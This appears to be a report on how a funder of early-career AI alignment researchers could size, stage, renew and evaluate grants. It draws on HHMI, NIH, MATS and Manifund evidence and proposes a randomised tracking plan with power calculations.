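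*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) compared 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 with winners of prestigious early-career prizes who relied mainly on NIH funding. The comparison gave more weight to prizewinners whose records resembled those of the HHMI scientists. HHMI support was associated with 39% more papers overall and 96% more papers in the most-cited 1%. The HHMI scientists also published 35% more papers that did worse than anything they had written before their appointment. The increase in both hits and flops suggests that they took bigger risks, and the subjects of their papers also changed more.

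The effect of HHMI's patience is hard to separate from that of its large budgets and famous name, and matching scientists on past records cannot capture everything the selection panel saw in them. HHMI's scientists were also well established. Most were close to tenure, and they published an average of 29 papers in the five years after their appointment.

HHMI could commit for five years because it had so much of each applicant's work to judge. Five years at $60,000 would cost $300,000 a person, so the invented funder could support only eight people. With three noisy reviews of each applicant, it would have little reason to think it had chosen the right eight. If AI is doing much of the research within two years, the last three years of each award could also be wasted.

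Funders could copy some of HHMI's methods at almost no cost. Scientists believed that HHMI's first review was lenient and mostly checked whether they had started something uncertain. Azoulay and colleagues confirmed that the second review depended much more on performance. HHMI also asked for only five papers and a short plan, and gave detailed criticism. Alignment funders could ask a newcomer for one piece of work and a page on what went wrong.

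Researchers sometimes do risky work on NIH grants. In 1980 NIH reviewers told the biologist Mario Capecchi to drop the third of his three proposed projects, on altering chosen genes in mammalian cells. He spent most of the grant on it anyway, and the work later earned him a share of a Nobel Prize. But he had four years to produce evidence before his renewal, and the same choice would have been foolish on a three-month grant.

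### Many small grants or a few large ones

Public science funding is fairly concentrated. *Individual Research Behaviors and Research Funding Acquisition Across Fields and Career Periods* cites an estimate that the top 1% of researchers receive about 10% of NIH project grant money. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* argues that the Matthew effect can exaggerate real differences between researchers, so that funders overlook equally good proposals from lesser-known researchers.

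Evidence from Canadian university researchers weakens the case for concentrating funding in large grants. *Big Science vs. Little Science* (Fortin and Currie, 2013) compared researchers in three disciplines and found that those with more money had only slightly more impact, whether measured by papers, citations, highly cited papers or the single most-cited paper. Impact generally rose more slowly than funding, so larger grants produced less per dollar. Researchers who also had money from a second federal agency were no more productive than those without it.

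The weak relation is striking because better researchers tend to win larger grants, which should make large grants look more productive than they are. But a large grant may pay for inherently expensive work. All of these researchers also had university posts, whereas the invented funder's grants cover people's living costs.

Living costs set a minimum grant size. If output rose with the square root of a grant's size, splitting $60,000 between two people would yield 41% more than giving it all to one. But if each needs $50,000 to live for a year, neither can work full time for a year on $30,000, and the gain may vanish. For personal grants, the funder should shorten the grant before lowering the monthly rate, or give small sums to people who already have an income.

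### One stage or two

The hypothetical funder could spend its $2.4 million on 40 year-long grants of $60,000. Or it could make 80 three-month grants of $15,000 and then renew 20 of them for a year at $60,000 each. Under either plan, it would pay $5,000 a month for 480 months of work.

The table assumes that everyone loses a month to settling in and looking for what comes next, and that the 20 people with renewals lose another two weeks at the end of their year.

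| | 40 year-long grants | 80 short grants, 20 renewals |
|---|---|---|
| People who get a chance | 40 | 80 |
| Months paid for | 480 | 480 |
| Months lost | 40 | 90 |
| Months of research | 440 | 390 |
| People who must leave after three months | 0 | 60 |

The staged plan loses 11% of the research time, but half of its money goes to people whose work the funder has seen. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how well three months of work predict the following year's. If reviewers' original scores correlate at 0.2 with later quality, and results are as uneven as those of NIH grants, with a standard deviation twice the average, the staged plan breaks even when performance in the trial correlates at about 0.26 with later quality. At 0.4, it produces about 13% more than the year-long grants, and at 0.2 about 5% less. If researchers differ less, with a standard deviation of half the average, the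 break-even correlation rises to 0.51.

A correlation of 0.4 between performance in the trial and later performance is plausible, since work samples correlate at about 0.33 with job performance in ordinary hiring and usually last hours rather than months. The funder would see whether someone keeps going after an experiment fails, responds to criticism and enjoys the work. It would learn less about who will be exceptional. The employers MATS interviewed thought three months was often too short to tell who could work independently. A short trial also rewards quick results, so it may push newcomers towards low-risk projects. Reviewing 80 renewal requests three times each would add about $24,000, or 1% of the budget.

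The calculation leaves out who would accept the offer. An applicant with a one-in-four chance of renewal can expect six paid months on average, compared with twelve under the other plan. Someone with a good job, children or a visa to maintain may sensibly refuse, while someone with savings or no better option will accept. If the strongest applicants refuse, the funder will be using the trial to pick the best of a weaker group.

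Even a short gap in funding can end a research career. In *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps*, Tham, Staudt and colleagues (2024) used US tax and earnings records to study laboratories whose NIH grants were renewed, some more than 30 days late. In laboratories with a single main grant, a late renewal made staff 3 percentage points more likely to have no job in the United States, a 40% increase. For graduate students and postdocs, the increase was 6.1 points. About half of those pushed out of US jobs seem to have left the country, and most then published less. Those who kept working in the United States earned 20% less than colleagues whose funding had continued.

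In laboratories with several such grants, delays had no effect on anyone's job or pay. An independent researcher on one personal grant has no other grant to cover a delay. Delays of more than 90 days did no more harm than shorter ones, which suggests that people start leaving as soon as the money is in doubt. One laboratory head told Tham and colleagues that a technician had taken another job by the time the renewal arrived.

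A six-month first grant is a reasonable compromise. The hypothetical funder could make 46 of these grants at $30,000 each, renew 14 for a year at $60,000 each, and give the other 32 people an extra month's pay, for a total of $2.38 million. It should still offer a full year from the start to strong applicants who would have to leave a job, and to applicants who have already finished good research alone, because they are the ones it least needs to test.

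One reviewer of the six-funder replication described a similar trade-off in university science. The reviewer wrote that shorter fellowships would give more people a chance to be lucky, but would also mean more applications and more stress. As a compromise, the reviewer suggested bridge grants, which support people between awards. Canada's health research agency already gives them to highly ranked applicants it could not otherwise fund.

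### Support other than salary

Some newcomers already have an income but need other support. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship 2027*, open for applications until 20 December 2026, supports doctoral students who study how AI systems with different objectives can cooperate. Fellows get $7,000 a year for conferences and computing and $600 for their wellbeing and productivity, but this round doesn't cover tuition or living costs. They can easily extend the fellowship each year if they stay on the subject and the foundation has the money. With the $60,000 from one grant, the invented funder could offer seven students the same budgets for a year. This would probably make less difference to each student than the grant would to its recipient, because the students would be doing doctorates anyway, though it might draw some towards alignment.

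Computing matters most for experiments on large models. In August 2026 Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* offered up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, the company's service for training models, to people doing safety research on models whose weights anyone can download. Its suggested topics include safeguards that survive further training and ways to predict the worst a released model could do. Grantees cannot spend credits on rent, and the credits are worth their face value only to someone who would have bought that much computing anyway. Credits also encourage researchers to choose questions that Tinker can help answer. A funder that can pay for computing in cash should let the grantee choose the supplier.

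Large funders sometimes offer grants in a wide range of sizes. In *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025), Open Philanthropy invited requests ranging from quick funding for access to AI models to the costs of starting a new organisation.

Office space and colleagues are harder for researchers to get on their own. The Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* offers office space in San Francisco or Berlin, computing, paid travel to events and access to advisers, alongside grants that are typically $30,000 to $100,000. Applicants can ask for any combination, but Foresight strongly prefers people who will work in person at its offices and considers requests for money alone only in exceptional cases. This preference makes sense if peers are as valuable as MATS alumni reported, but it largely excludes people who cannot move. The review also takes about three months after the deadline,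 a long wait for someone without a salary.

The invented funder has no office, but it can rent desks for grantees who live near an existing research hub and pay for the others to visit. It could also pay experienced researchers to advise grantees, if it could find researchers with the time. An hour every two weeks for each of the 40 grantees would take 1,040 hours a year. At $100 an hour, that would cost $104,000, less than two grants.

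### Renewal, notice and help to leave

Renewals need different standards from first grants. In a December 2020 question-and-answer session, the Long-Term Future Fund (2020) said its bar tended to be higher for renewals than for first grants. The fund was willing to back people who would probably not succeed, but it did not want to fund a project again once it was clearly failing. Most of its grants to individuals were for career changes or single projects, so it did not expect to renew them. It did renew grants to some people who had made strong progress, including Robert Miles, whose videos it had first funded in 2019.

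A higher bar for renewal is sensible because part of the value of a first grant is what the funder learns about the person, and the funder learns less from a second. But the funder should judge the person's progress rather than whether the original idea worked. At the first renewal, it should ask what the grantee tried, what they now believe that they didn't before, and whether someone who knows the subject found the work useful. A grantee who dropped the plan in the second month for a good reason may deserve renewal more than one who completed it mechanically. Like HHMI, the funder can leave the stricter judgement of results to the second renewal.

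The funder should also ask whether working alone is still the best option. Adam Gleave, one of the fund's managers, thought it was hard to do great work independently and wanted a compelling case that no organisation would suit the applicant. Some of his fellow managers worried more about bad incentives in universities and other established organisations. For someone who has held two grants, the funder could decide case by case, by asking where they have applied for jobs and what happened.

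Grantees need to know early whether they will be renewed. HHMI keeps paying scientists for two years after deciding not to renew their funding, so that they can find other money without closing their laboratories. A small funder cannot do that, but it can promise a decision eight weeks before the money runs out. A six-month grant would then give the funder about four months of work to judge, while a three-month grant would force a decision after five weeks, when many newcomers have barely run an experiment. A funder that insists on three-month trials should instead give a month's pay to the people it does not renew. At $5,000 a person, this would reduce the number of renewals from 20 to 14.

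Bol and colleagues recommend telling unsuccessful applicants how close they came, since those who narrowly lose may wrongly conclude that another attempt is hopeless. A grantee who is refused a renewal has more reason to conclude this, so the funder should say whether it lacked the money or did not think the work was going well, and in the second case explain why.

The Long-Term Future Fund forwarded some applications to other funders with the applicant's permission, but in 2020 it had no systematic way to help grantees find their next funding. One manager considered copying the "demo days" at which start-ups pitch to investors, but doubted that there were enough funders to attend. There are more funders and employers in 2026, and several could share one event. An officer can also write each departing grantee a factual reference, introduce them to two or three possible employers and let them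 spend the last month of the grant applying for jobs. At three hours per person, this would take 96 hours for 32 departing grantees.

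## Measuring what the grants produced

Two years after the invented round, the funder will want to know whether its $2.4 million made any difference. It cannot find out by counting successful grantees, because some would have succeeded without the money. Training programmes in the field have mostly not answered the same question about their own work. An evaluation specialist who recently audited 17 of them found that none had published a comparison with rejected applicants and only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their claims.

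### Papers and citations

Papers are easy to count, but they take time to appear, so recent grantees look worse than earlier ones. The table shows how many MATS alumni, as of May 2026, had published anything after the programme. MATS splits most cohorts into two groups, such as 6.0 and 6.1, which the table combines.

| Cohort | Alumni | With a publication | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth | 51 | 33 | 65% |
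| Sixth | 75 | 57 | 76% |
| Seventh | 73 | 56 | 77% |
| Eighth | 96 | 57 | 59% |
| Ninth | 87 | 12 | 14% |

The sixth cohort had about two years to publish, and the ninth only about six months. MATS's *C4 — Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* attributes most of the apparent decline to this difference, and the eighth cohort's record supports that. When MATS surveyed alumni in the third quarter of 2025, 36% of the 33 respondents from the eighth cohort had published. By May 2026, 59% of the whole cohort had, even though the survey had probably over-represented successful people.

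The fifth cohort had the longest to publish but still trails the sixth and seventh, so time does not explain all the differences between cohorts. The table also cannot show whether the ninth cohort is weaker. Its share is half the 30% we would expect after six months if people published at a constant rate and reached 76% after 24 months, but papers take months to write, so few appear early. The funder should record the date of each paper and compare every group the same length of time after the decision, such as 24 months.

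Citation counts depend even more on age. In its call for summer 2026 applicants, MATS listed more than 150 papers and 7,400 citations. By November, its website listed 215 papers and 17,000 citations. Citations had risen by about 130% and papers by only about 43%, probably because people kept citing the older papers. Barring retractions, these totals cannot fall, however weak the newer cohorts are.

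Neither count measures what a programme added to the work. MATS asked alumni about this directly in the survey of its first four cohorts, and 8% said the programme had made their publication "much higher" in quality. These answers are guesses, because alumni can't know what paper they would have written without the programme.

### Ratings by mentors and other experts

Supervisors see work that never becomes a paper. MATS mentors rate each fellow on domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the programme's mission. MATS's *D5 — Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* tests whether these ratings are separate by finding the single weighted combination of the four that captures the most variation. This combination would capture about 25% of the variation if the ratings were unrelated, and all of it if they were identical. In the sixth to ninth cohorts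 it captured 60 to 69%, with nearly equal weight on each rating, which implies an average correlation of roughly 0.45 to 0.6 between pairs of ratings.

MATS calls this a halo effect, in which a good general impression raises every score. Good researchers may also be better at all four things, and correlations cannot separate the two explanations. Asking different people to score different qualities would help to tell them apart. MATS also understates the second pattern in the ratings, saying it accounts for 10 to 15% of the variation, although its own table gives 21 to 23%. The four scores therefore contain some separate information, but a funder should not treat high marks on all four as four independent pieces of evidence.

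Independent researchers have no supervisor, so their funder would have to pay experts to read their work. MATS has tried something similar by having reviewers score the research plan each fellow writes during the programme. MATS's *D6 — Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* found that these scores correlated with mentors' ratings at only 0.23, 0.11 and 0.06 in three cohorts. The scores' correlations with later publication were between –0.04 and 0.08.

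MATS concludes that mentors' ratings are the better measure. But weak agreement between two sets of judges does not show which set is wrong, and with 72 to 98 fellows in each comparison, the margins of error are about ±0.2. The ninth cohort also had too few publications to test any prediction. The clearest lesson is that experts should judge finished work, because a good plan can still fail to produce useful results. Expert judgments are noisy, as the NIH and NeurIPS experiments showed, but the other measures capture little about whether the research is correct or matters for alignment.

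### Jobs and new researchers

For *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Clay looked up 647 alumni of nine fellowships on LinkedIn and estimated that about 80% were still working in AI safety. He had no formal definition of that work, judged each case quickly and could include only people who had listed the fellowship. He estimated that about 4.5% worked at leading AI companies outside their safety teams. More than a fifth of the alumni had done at least one other fellowship, so adding up every programme's reported successes would count many careers twice.

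A job also shows little about the grant's effect unless the funder knows whether the grantee would have found similar work anyway and whether the employer would have hired someone equally good. To help answer the second question, the funder could ask each employer what it would have done if the grantee had not applied.

Coefficient Giving's 2023 survey started with people's careers and traced which programmes had influenced them. In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, Bergal reports that 60% of respondents listed something her team was funding. Such a survey can find influences that a programme's own records miss, but it cannot give a success rate because it leaves out most people who received the same support and then left the field.

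The AI Safety Camp assessment used cost per new researcher, which is meant to exclude people who would have entered the field anyway. However, this measure counts a brilliant researcher with a long career the same as a mediocre one who quits after a year.

### Quality-adjusted research years

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, tried to correct for such differences with the quality-adjusted research year, or QARY. The Center for AI Safety's *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (2023) defines one QARY as 2,000 hours of work, done now, by a research scientist of average ability at peak productivity. The scientist works on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, which means making models resist inputs designed to fool them. The model weights other people and topics up or down:

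QARYs = type of researcher × ability × the sum, over a career, of (time spent on research × relevance × productivity × time discount × chance of still working in AI)

A programme's benefit is the total QARYs with it minus the total without it. Suppose each of the invented funder's grants raises someone's chance of becoming an alignment researcher from 30% to 50%, for a career of ten years, and the other weights are all 1. In the model, each year's research counts for 20% less than the previous year's, so ten years count as 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 and so on, or about 4.5 years of research today. Each grant then produces 0.2 × 4.5 = 0.9 QARYs, and the 40 grants produce 36, or 15 per million dollars.

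The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|
| As above | 15 |
| Two useful years instead of ten | 6 |
| The grant adds 5 percentage points, as NIH fellowships roughly did | 4 |
| The topic is ten times as relevant | 149 |

The last row is plausible. The Center gave a weight of ten to research on trojans, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. It also counted a professor as ten scientists and an engineer as a tenth of one. Weights like these help explain why its cost-effectiveness model rated a $5,200 social event at NeurIPS at 29,000 QARYs per million dollars, about 170 times as cost-effective as paying a talented scientist for a year. The event cost very little per person, and the Center assumed that it shifted attendees' research slightly towards safety for years.

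The estimate of that shift came from asking people who knew the programmes. A footnote describes this as "not a robust method for estimating such an important parameter" and recommends comparing participants' research records with those of a control group. The discount rate is also open to dispute. The Center for AI Safety explains that under its default rate, one research year today is worth six in eight years' time. For someone who thinks research becomes 20% more valuable each year, a research year today is worth only 0.23 of one eight years later.

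A funder should use the QARY model to find out which guesses matter most, rather than publish a single QARY figure as its result. In the invented round, the guesses that matter most are about the relevance of the work and the change in each person's chances, so the funder should spend its measurement budget on those.

### What Timaeus was worth

Later funding is a convenient measure because it is already in dollars. Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) uses it to value the first grant to Timaeus, the research group that Hoogland and colleagues founded, as if the grant were a stake in a start-up. The calculation has four steps.

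1. Timaeus raised $599,700 in 2023, of which about $143,000 came from Manifund's regrantors.
2. In 2026 it merged into a new organisation, Resolution, which received $160 million from Coefficient Giving.
3. Manifund credits Timaeus with 20% of that, or $32 million.
4. That is 53 times what Timaeus raised in 2023, so the $143,000 stake is now worth $7.6 million.

On this valuation, one grant more than repays the $5.2 million that Manifund has spent on regranting in total.

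The calculation leaves out dilution. Manifund assumes that Timaeus sold the same share of itself in every year it raised money. If that share was 20%, the three later years of fundraising would have left the first investors with 51% of their original stake (0.8³), worth $3.9 million. The stake would cover the regranting budget only if Timaeus sold less than about 12% a year. The 20% credit is also a guess, although Manifund calls it conservative because about half of Resolution's founding team seems to have come from Timaeus.

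A deeper problem is that Coefficient's $160 million grant is the cost of research that has mostly not happened yet, whereas investors pay for a share of future profits. Using the grant as the value of Timaeus assumes that Coefficient judged correctly, that the benefit of research is proportional to its budget and that earlier grants did not influence this one. The Dutch study of early-career grants gives a reason to doubt the last assumption, because applicants who narrowly won went on to raise far more money than those who narrowly lost, without publishing more. Coefficient Giving's *Going bigger* (2026), on its effective giving work, describes later funding for young charities as a "promising signal". Treating later funding as a signal is reasonable as long as the funders are not all copying one another.

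The first grant can be credited with only part of Timaeus's value, even if that value is estimated correctly. According to Hoogland and Richardson, the grant mainly brought the research forward by months. Another funder gave $455,000 the same autumn. If there was a 25% chance that Timaeus would never have existed without the first grant, and the grant otherwise made no difference, the diluted stake would be worth about $1 million, still nearly seven times what the regrantors paid.

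Manifund argues that a few months matter a great deal because, in one forecast, the leading AI company is only three months ahead when it fully automates its research. But starting one project three months earlier in 2023 does not give the whole field three more months at the end.

Manifund defends choosing its examples in hindsight by saying that "looking at a few successes can prove the value of our program". This is partly right. If one grant really produced more value than the whole budget, the programme was worthwhile whatever happened to the other grants, provided none did serious harm. But one success is much weaker evidence that regrantors choose well. Suppose 20 funders each make 50 grants at random, and one grant in 1,000 leads to something like Resolution. There is a 63% chance that at least one funder will make such a grant, and that funder will look skilled despite having chosen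 at random.

Manifund thinks Timaeus could be the best AI safety grant of 2023 on this measure, so it is the grant most likely to make its funder look good. A fairer test would cover every regrant from that year, compare each with what the regrantor expected at the time, and report the results with and without Timaeus.

### When AI does the work

AI agents can now run experiments and write up the results, so a paper is weaker evidence of a newcomer's effort or skill than it used to be. A workshop on mechanistic interpretability, which studies models' internal computations, received 143 submissions in 2024 and 801 in 2026. Single-author papers rose from 9% to 24% of submissions, and a detector attributed more of the text in these papers to AI than in the others. The field was also growing, and the organisers did not try to separate the effect of that growth from the effect of AI.

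NeurIPS saw a similar change in its track for position papers, which argue for a point of view. Its 2026 rules allowed AI only for copy-editing and other minor changes. NeurIPS (2026) reports that the detector Pangram flagged every passage in 28% of submissions, up from 8% a year earlier. The organisers rejected 178 papers (18%) without review and asked for evidence that people had written another 123. The figures depend heavily on Pangram's settings. When the organisers had it judge passages of about 100 words instead of 250 to 350, the share of papers with at least 90% of their text flagged fell from 43% to 13%.

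Checking content is harder than checking style. The detection company GPTZero found references in NeurIPS papers with errors no human would plausibly make, such as several invented authors added to a real paper. The main track had 21,575 submissions in 2025, too many for close scrutiny (Fortune, 2026). Good prose has also become a worse guide to quality. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2026) found that more complex writing was associated with a higher chance of publication in a peer-reviewed venue among papers written without AI, but with lower assessments of merit among AI-assisted papers.

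*LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation* (2026) examined 69,209 articles in health informatics and found that AI assistance was not simply a mark of weaker scholarship. It recommends judging papers by their quality and by whether the authors can answer for them, and funders should do the same. But if a grantee could have produced a paper in a few evenings with an AI agent, even a good paper is little evidence of what a $60,000 grant added.

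AI reviewers will not solve the problem. At the interpretability workshop, 24 heavily AI-written papers each had at least one review that seemed human-written and at least one that seemed AI-written. The reviews that seemed AI-written scored these papers 1.38 points higher on average.

### What people do when a measure pays

Grantees will notice which results get grants renewed. If the funder counts papers, grantees can split one finding into three papers or choose questions that an AI agent can answer in a few days. If it counts jobs, they may take the first job with "safety" in the title, and programmes will prefer applicants employers already want.

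Rewarding grantmakers when their grantees win later funding would also change what grantmakers do. Manifund wants people who make great early donations to gain more influence. If later grants determine which donations count as great, a regrantor does best by guessing what Coefficient will like in three years. Backing an unfashionable project, the kind that regranting should be good at finding, would gain the regrantor no influence.

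Manifund has also tried impact certificates, which let investors pay for a project now and sell their share of the credit to a later funder if it succeeds. A buyer who studied the results would judge the project without relying on the size of other people's grants. But after two rounds, Manifund thought the hardest part was finding such a buyer.

The invented funder can reduce these pressures by basing renewals on what the grantee tried and learned, and using the two-year measures only to judge its own procedure. It should tell grantees this when it makes the award, and keep to it.

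### A tracking plan

The funder should publish its measures before it makes any offers, so that it cannot later pick the measures that make its grants look best. The plan below is to follow the 150 shortlisted applicants and 50 applicants chosen at random from those rejected at screening. Costs are calculated at $100 an hour.

| When | What to do | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Before the decision | Reviewers add two forecasts to each of the 450 reviews, at five minutes a review | $3,750 |
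| 12 and 24 months after | Look up each person's job, papers and funding, at 20 minutes a person each time | $13,300 |
| 12 and 24 months after | Pay each person $50 to answer a short survey | $20,000 |
| 24 months after | Hold 15-minute calls with 100 people about their work | $2,500 |
| 24 months after | Have three experts each spend an hour on each person's work | $30,000 |

The total is about $70,000, or 2.9% of the budget. That is slightly more than one average grant.

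Each reviewer forecasts the chance that the applicant will be working mainly on alignment research in 24 months, once assuming a grant and once assuming none. The funder can score a forecast by squaring the difference between it and the result, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. Lower scores are better. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25, while someone who says 80% and is right eight times out of ten averages 0.16. Writing forecasts down matters because people easily forget how unsure they were. In one senior researcher's ratings of 60 junior AI safety researchers over time, the two who had done best were initially rated "somewhat above average" and "below average".

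Rejected applicants will probably answer surveys less often than grantees, even if they agreed to a follow-up when they applied. The funder should therefore base the main comparison on public records, which it can search equally thoroughly for everyone, and report each group's survey response rate.

For the blind rating, each person submits their best work since the decision. The funder could include the 45 applicants in the draw, the 25 it accepted outright and 30 of those it clearly rejected. Someone outside the panel removes names and any mention of funding. In the call, each person explains one research decision and what would change their mind about the result, and the experts read an anonymous transcript alongside the work. This makes it harder for people to get credit for an AI-written paper they do not understand.

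People who have produced nothing should get the lowest score. If the funder left them out of the analysis, a grant that kept weaker researchers in the field could seem to lower the average quality of recipients' work.

### What the draw can reveal

The draw among 45 close calls is the best evidence in the plan, because chance alone separates the 15 winners from the 30 losers. But these are small groups. Suppose 50% of winners and 30% of losers are doing alignment research two years later. The standard error of the gap, which measures how much it would vary by luck, is

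√(0.5 × 0.5/15 + 0.3 × 0.7/30) = 0.154, or about 15 percentage points

A funder has an 80% chance of detecting a gap at the usual 5% significance level only if the true gap is at least about 2.8 times its standard error. One round is therefore enough to reliably detect only a gap of about 43 points or more. Detecting the 20-point gap takes about 70 winners and 140 losers, or five rounds. If the true effect were only 6 points, near the top of the range for NIH fellowships, the funder would need about 730 winners, or 49 rounds. A single round with no significant difference would therefore be very weak evidence that the grants had failed.

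Entering losers in the next draw would weaken the experiment further. If a third of them won that draw, and the grant worked equally well for them, a true effect of 20 points would appear as a gap of about 13, and the funder would need more than twice as many people to detect it. The funder can still enter them, but it should record who wins later and adjust the estimate. It doesn't need to adjust for money that losers get from other funders, because that money is part of what happens without the grant.

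People who run training programmes have objected to experiments of this kind. One argued that random selection would waste the time of scarce mentors and that the most important results take 6 to 18 months to appear. The first objection is weak here because the invented funder draws lots only among applicants it cannot reliably rank, and the delay in results is a reason to start early. A programme that refuses to randomise can still use its existing scores to compare the people it narrowly accepted with those it narrowly rejected, if it has their consent or another legal basis for using the data.

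Another objection is that most of the value may come from a few outstanding people, and a draw among borderline applicants does not measure what a grant does for them. A grant may change little for such people, but the funder cannot assume this about the 25 it accepts outright. To estimate the effect on those 25, it has to rely on weaker evidence, such as the offers they turned down and how accurate the reviewers' forecasts were for everyone else.

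A single funder that held one draw a year would need about six years to detect a 20-point gap, because the fifth draw would come four years after the first and its results would take two more years. Five funders that held similar draws in the same year, and agreed on the measures beforehand, could detect it in two years.
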